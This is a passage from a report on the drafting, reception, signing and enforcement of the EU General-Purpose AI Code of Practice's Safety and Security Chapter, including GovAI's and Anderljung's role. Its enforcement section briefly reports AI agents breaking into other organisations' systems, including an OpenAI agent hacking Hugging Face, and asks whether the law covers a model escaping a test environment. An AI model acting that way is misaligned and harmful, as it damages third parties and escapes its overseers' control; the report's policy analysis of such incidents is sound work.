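The drafters also called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the AI Act, figures a group of AI experts had recently proposed. They praised the existing staff but said the Commission recruited too slowly and paid too little to compete for leading specialists. Their model was the UK's AI Security Institute, which had its own headhunters, offered unusually high government salaries and sent recruiters to California. They also said urgent deadlines left nobody at the AI Office free to follow the latest technical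 developments, and proposed a separate foresight unit to do this.

Some of these requests resemble positions that Anderljung had taken before. *From Principles to Rules* had called for regulators to build expertise urgently and for requirements to change as knowledge improved. But the statement carries no individual names, and the confidentiality rule covers the discussions behind the Code. The statement is evidence of what the nine agreed to say together, but not of what Anderljung contributed or of GovAI's institutional position.

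### How many companies would the rules cover?

The drafters said they had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the Act's systemic-risk duties, and they had repeatedly told the AI Office about this assumption. They based it on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is tied to the most advanced models. Only a handful of models exceeded the compute threshold when the Act passed, but the drafters warned that hundreds could do so within a few years.

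A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Gomez and colleagues cited an estimate that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half. A model just above the threshold can then be far behind the most advanced models but still face the same legal presumption.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), GovAI researchers Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed various compute thresholds through 2028, to inform regulation that relies on such thresholds. One provider can release many models, so hundreds of models above the threshold would not by themselves disprove the assumption of 5 to 15 providers. But the assumption would be harder to sustain if smaller developers built some of those models.

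The number of providers also affects the argument for flexible rules. Schuett and colleagues assumed that only a few wealthy companies built the most advanced models and that they could cope with legal uncertainty. A small developer would find it harder to work out what a general requirement meant, or to pay for outside evaluators and separate risk staff. The Code lets smaller companies use simpler reports and management structures, but they must still assess and limit systemic risk.

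As remedies, the drafters suggested that the Commission could raise the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, consider criteria based on capabilities, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models. A higher threshold would be the simplest to apply, but the Commission would have to keep raising it as training runs grew. Capabilities are closer to what the Act is meant to regulate, but harder to measure than computation.

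In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), GovAI researchers examined how to regulate companies that modify other developers' models. Such a company can remove safeguards or add dangerous abilities by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new data, without paying to build a large model from scratch. The Code deals with these companies mainly through the original developer, which must tell them how to report serious incidents. A company that modifies a model but has not signed the Code makes no commitments under it.

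## How did outsiders react to the drafters and their text?

Most public criticism of the drafting concerned large technology companies' access to the drafters, not the drafters themselves. Safety researchers and leading members of the European Parliament welcomed the Safety and Security Chapter. Companies complained about the Code as a whole, but most large Western providers signed it, with Meta the main exception. No published criticism appears to single out GovAI or Anderljung.

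### The appointments

The debate began before the AI Office had chosen anyone to lead the drafting. In August 2024 Kai Zenner, head of office for the German MEP Axel Voss, and Cornelia Kutterer, managing director of the consultancy Considerati, predicted in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* (2024) that the chairs would be the "de facto pen holders". They wanted chairs with expertise in general-purpose models and experience of running committees at European or international level.

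Zenner and Kutterer also considered the chairs' independence crucial because of the EU's experience with its 2018 code on disinformation. Many auditors thought that code let companies do too little, too late, and the Commission later pushed the participants to accept an independent academic as chair. The two wanted strong EU representation but also a significant number of well-known experts from elsewhere, because many leading specialists in AI safety worked outside the EU and foreign companies might accept the result more readily if such people had helped to write it.

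The AI Office first leaned towards a closed process and appointed independent chairs after public and political pressure, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

In late September Voss and two MEPs from other party groups, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, sent the Commission a written question asking how it was selecting the chairs and how those chairs could produce an adequate Code in so little time. Kroet (2024) reported in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* that the Commission had not replied when it announced the thirteen names on 30 September. Bertuzzi (2024) wrote in *EU lawmakers question commission’s selection of chairs* that a change in the Commission's leadership may have disrupted the appointments.

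Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* adds that the MEPs questioned the working group leaders' international expertise. The MEPs wrote before the Commission had published any names, so they cannot have been judging Anderljung or any other individual.

Alexander Peukert, the law professor who co-chaired Working Group 1, later called it remarkable that most of the thirteen worked at institutions outside the EU. Three were at Stanford, Anderljung was at GovAI, and others were at Oxford, Cambridge, Montréal and Ottawa.

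The Commission's stated criteria partly answer this criticism. It selected for expertise, ability and independence, and also considered geographical diversity. Independent experts did not need to be based in the EU to take part. An employer's location is also a weak guide to a person's ties to Europe, since Schaake is a Dutch former MEP and Anderljung is Swedish.

### Who had access to the drafters

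In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of using privileged access to weaken the Code. Their evidence came from confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, the AI Office invited model providers to special workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies were invited, nearly half of the total.

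About 350 other organisations could take part only in large online meetings, where they could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were possible. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers.

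The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's timetable, which listed separate workshops for providers.

It is harder to show that this access changed the text. The campaigners' clearest example concerns large-scale illegal discrimination, which the second draft listed among the risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. But they made the request in papers sent to member states, so the example is better evidence of the influence of lobbying in general than of the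 workshops. Providers also lost some arguments, including the one over outside evaluation of their models.

The campaigners also alleged conflicts of interest at three organisations that the Commission had hired to support the drafting: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank. They did not allege conflicts among the thirteen experts. Wavestone, for example, had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. In June 2025, the two campaign groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the complaint focused on the two consultancies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they might be politically problematic.

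Complaints about access continued until the end. Days before publication, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access in the final stage. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre brief, Torchio and Goodger (2025) reported a similar complaint from experts in the working groups, who said the Commission had been open at first but became much less so around the time of the third draft.

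### Peukert's defence and his doubts

Peukert accepts that providers had a special position but thinks it was justified. Article 56 of the AI Act lets the AI Office invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and others may only "support the process". Only providers must obey the rules and can sign the Code, and they know the technology best. The chairs were also free to meet anyone else who asked.

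The legal argument is sound, but it does not establish how much access was fair. The companies that know most about the models also gain most from lenient rules. An open invitation to request meetings helps organisations with large policy teams more than charities where one or two people follow the whole process.

Peukert is less comfortable about accountability. The experts wrote the Code, the companies decided whether to sign it, and the Commission and the AI Board decided whether it was adequate. Nobody controlled all three steps. There was no formal vote, whereas European standards bodies have to seek consensus. Peukert confirms that the chairs adopted rules that some or even most participants rejected. He knows of no other case in which outside experts took over the drafting of an EU instrument short of legislation in this way.

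He also believes that the final text already respected the red lines of all the main parties, because otherwise it could not have been signed and approved within three weeks. This makes responsibility hard to trace. An outsider cannot tell, for instance, whether the experts, the AI Office or the companies wanted the weaker wording on whistleblowers. Peukert sees the positive assessments by the Commission and the AI Board as the Code's strongest claim to legitimacy.

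Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) viewed the process more favourably, calling it transparent and inclusive. It still proposed that the AI Office and the drafters publish an account of the difficulties they had faced, including deciding which meetings should be open and how to deal with corporate lobbying. The drafters would need the AI Office's consent to share inside details.

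### Verdicts on the Safety and Security Chapter

Specialists in AI risk management were among the warmest supporters. Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' safety frameworks, considered the Code "a major success". Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given in August, argued that companies had until then picked which dangers to test for. The chapter requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to cover four:

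- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people

No company's framework dealt fully with all four risks when the Code appeared, according to *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by Henry Papadatos in AI Frontiers. For example, Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation, and Meta's did not address loss of control. Both reviewers also valued the Code's requirement that companies describe how a harm might occur and estimate its likelihood. Campos thought some companies already made such estimates privately but withheld them for fear of bad publicity.

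These two reviews are not fully independent of each other or of the process. Campos commented on a draft of Papadatos's article, Papadatos had submitted feedback on the Code, and SaferAI advises companies on risk management. The reviews' comparison with earlier company practice is still useful because it uses published frameworks that anyone can check.

Papadatos also criticised the Code for letting companies set their own risk limits and for not addressing models that they use only internally, which could be an important source of loss-of-control risk. He added that fines might not deter companies that already spend far more than they earn.

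Torchio and Goodger called the Code an "acceptable compromise". They welcomed outside evaluation, but regretted that regulators may receive the full safety report so late. They recommended that companies send interim reports earlier and that the next revision restore the whistleblower protections. Both recommendations concern internal governance, the subject of Working Group 4. They also wanted the list of systemic risks to include discrimination.

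The two MEPs who lead the Parliament's monitoring of the AI Act, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, supported the final text. They urged every provider to sign it in full and warned that its value would depend on enforcement, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

Industry's objections were mostly broader. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code's "over-reach" would throttle the development of advanced models in Europe. Google's Kent Walker feared that the Code could slow Europe down, but promised that Google would sign it. In early July 2025 the heads of 46 companies asked for a two-year pause in the rules, which the Commission did not grant.

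Anthropic was more favourable when it announced that it would sign the Code. It said the Code's Frameworks built on its own safety policy, and asked for rules flexible enough to change with the technology. As an example of useful flexibility, it mentioned a recent update that clarified which attackers its security standard had to stop.

Campos cited what appears to be the same update as a warning. By his account, Anthropic removed insider threats from the standard ten days before releasing a new model, probably because the company was not ready to meet the original version. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company relaxed a rule because experience showed it was badly designed or because a launch was near.

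### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-six companies accepted the European Commission's first invitation to sign. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the US, and smaller European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, with no explanation of the difference. Many signatories are small companies for which the Safety and Security Chapter has little relevance.

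xAI signed this chapter and neither of the other two. The Act had anticipated the reverse, in which providers of less advanced models sign up only to the rules on transparency and copyright. For the matters Working Group 4 dealt with, xAI has therefore made the same commitments as Google or OpenAI.

Meta had threatened during the drafting to stay out unless the text changed significantly, and it is still not on the list. The large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing. The Act still applies to any models they offer in the EU.

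### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, require corrections and restrict a model's access to the market. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days earlier, OpenAI had published an account of how its safety work followed the Code (reported in Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

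The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office also opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers. The drafters had asked for a dedicated channel of this kind a year earlier.

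Their request for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit has gone largely unmet. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told an MEP that the safety unit had more than 40 staff and the whole office over 140, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

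Working Group 4's text has also needed explaining. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, on responsibility for risk. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It compares the Measure with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist. A company that wants to comply may therefore have struggled to tell from the Code alone what the Measure's four responsibilities required.

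The largest dispute so far concerns AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By October the EU was examining incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Lawyers disagree on this, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month.

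The answer matters for the Safety and Security Chapter because of the gap Papadatos had pointed out. If the Act does not cover a model still in testing, the Commission would find it hard to enforce the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents when such a model causes harm.

Another criticism is that the AI Office depends too much on companies' own definitions. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argued that companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose that these are decisions. She proposed a public classification that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The Code already requires companies to explain some of this reasoning, but mainly to the AI Office rather than the public.

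### What people said about GovAI and Anderljung

Campos is the only reviewer who named Anderljung. He listed Anderljung, with his GovAI affiliation, among the nine experts behind the Safety and Security Chapter, and credited the group's expertise with much of the chapter's success. He did not describe what Anderljung had contributed.

Critics have raised links to effective altruism, but about people other than the drafters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good it can, and parts of it prioritise preventing catastrophes that threaten humanity's long-term future. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reported in March that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had links to the movement, and contrasted its priorities with a tradition of AI ethics centred on human rights. GovAI's former fiscal sponsor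 belonged to the same movement, but Bertuzzi focused on the officials who enforce the rules.

Nobody appears to have publicly challenged Anderljung's role over GovAI's funders or its advice to AI companies. This is only weak evidence that outsiders examined these connections and found them harmless, because some of the details were never public.
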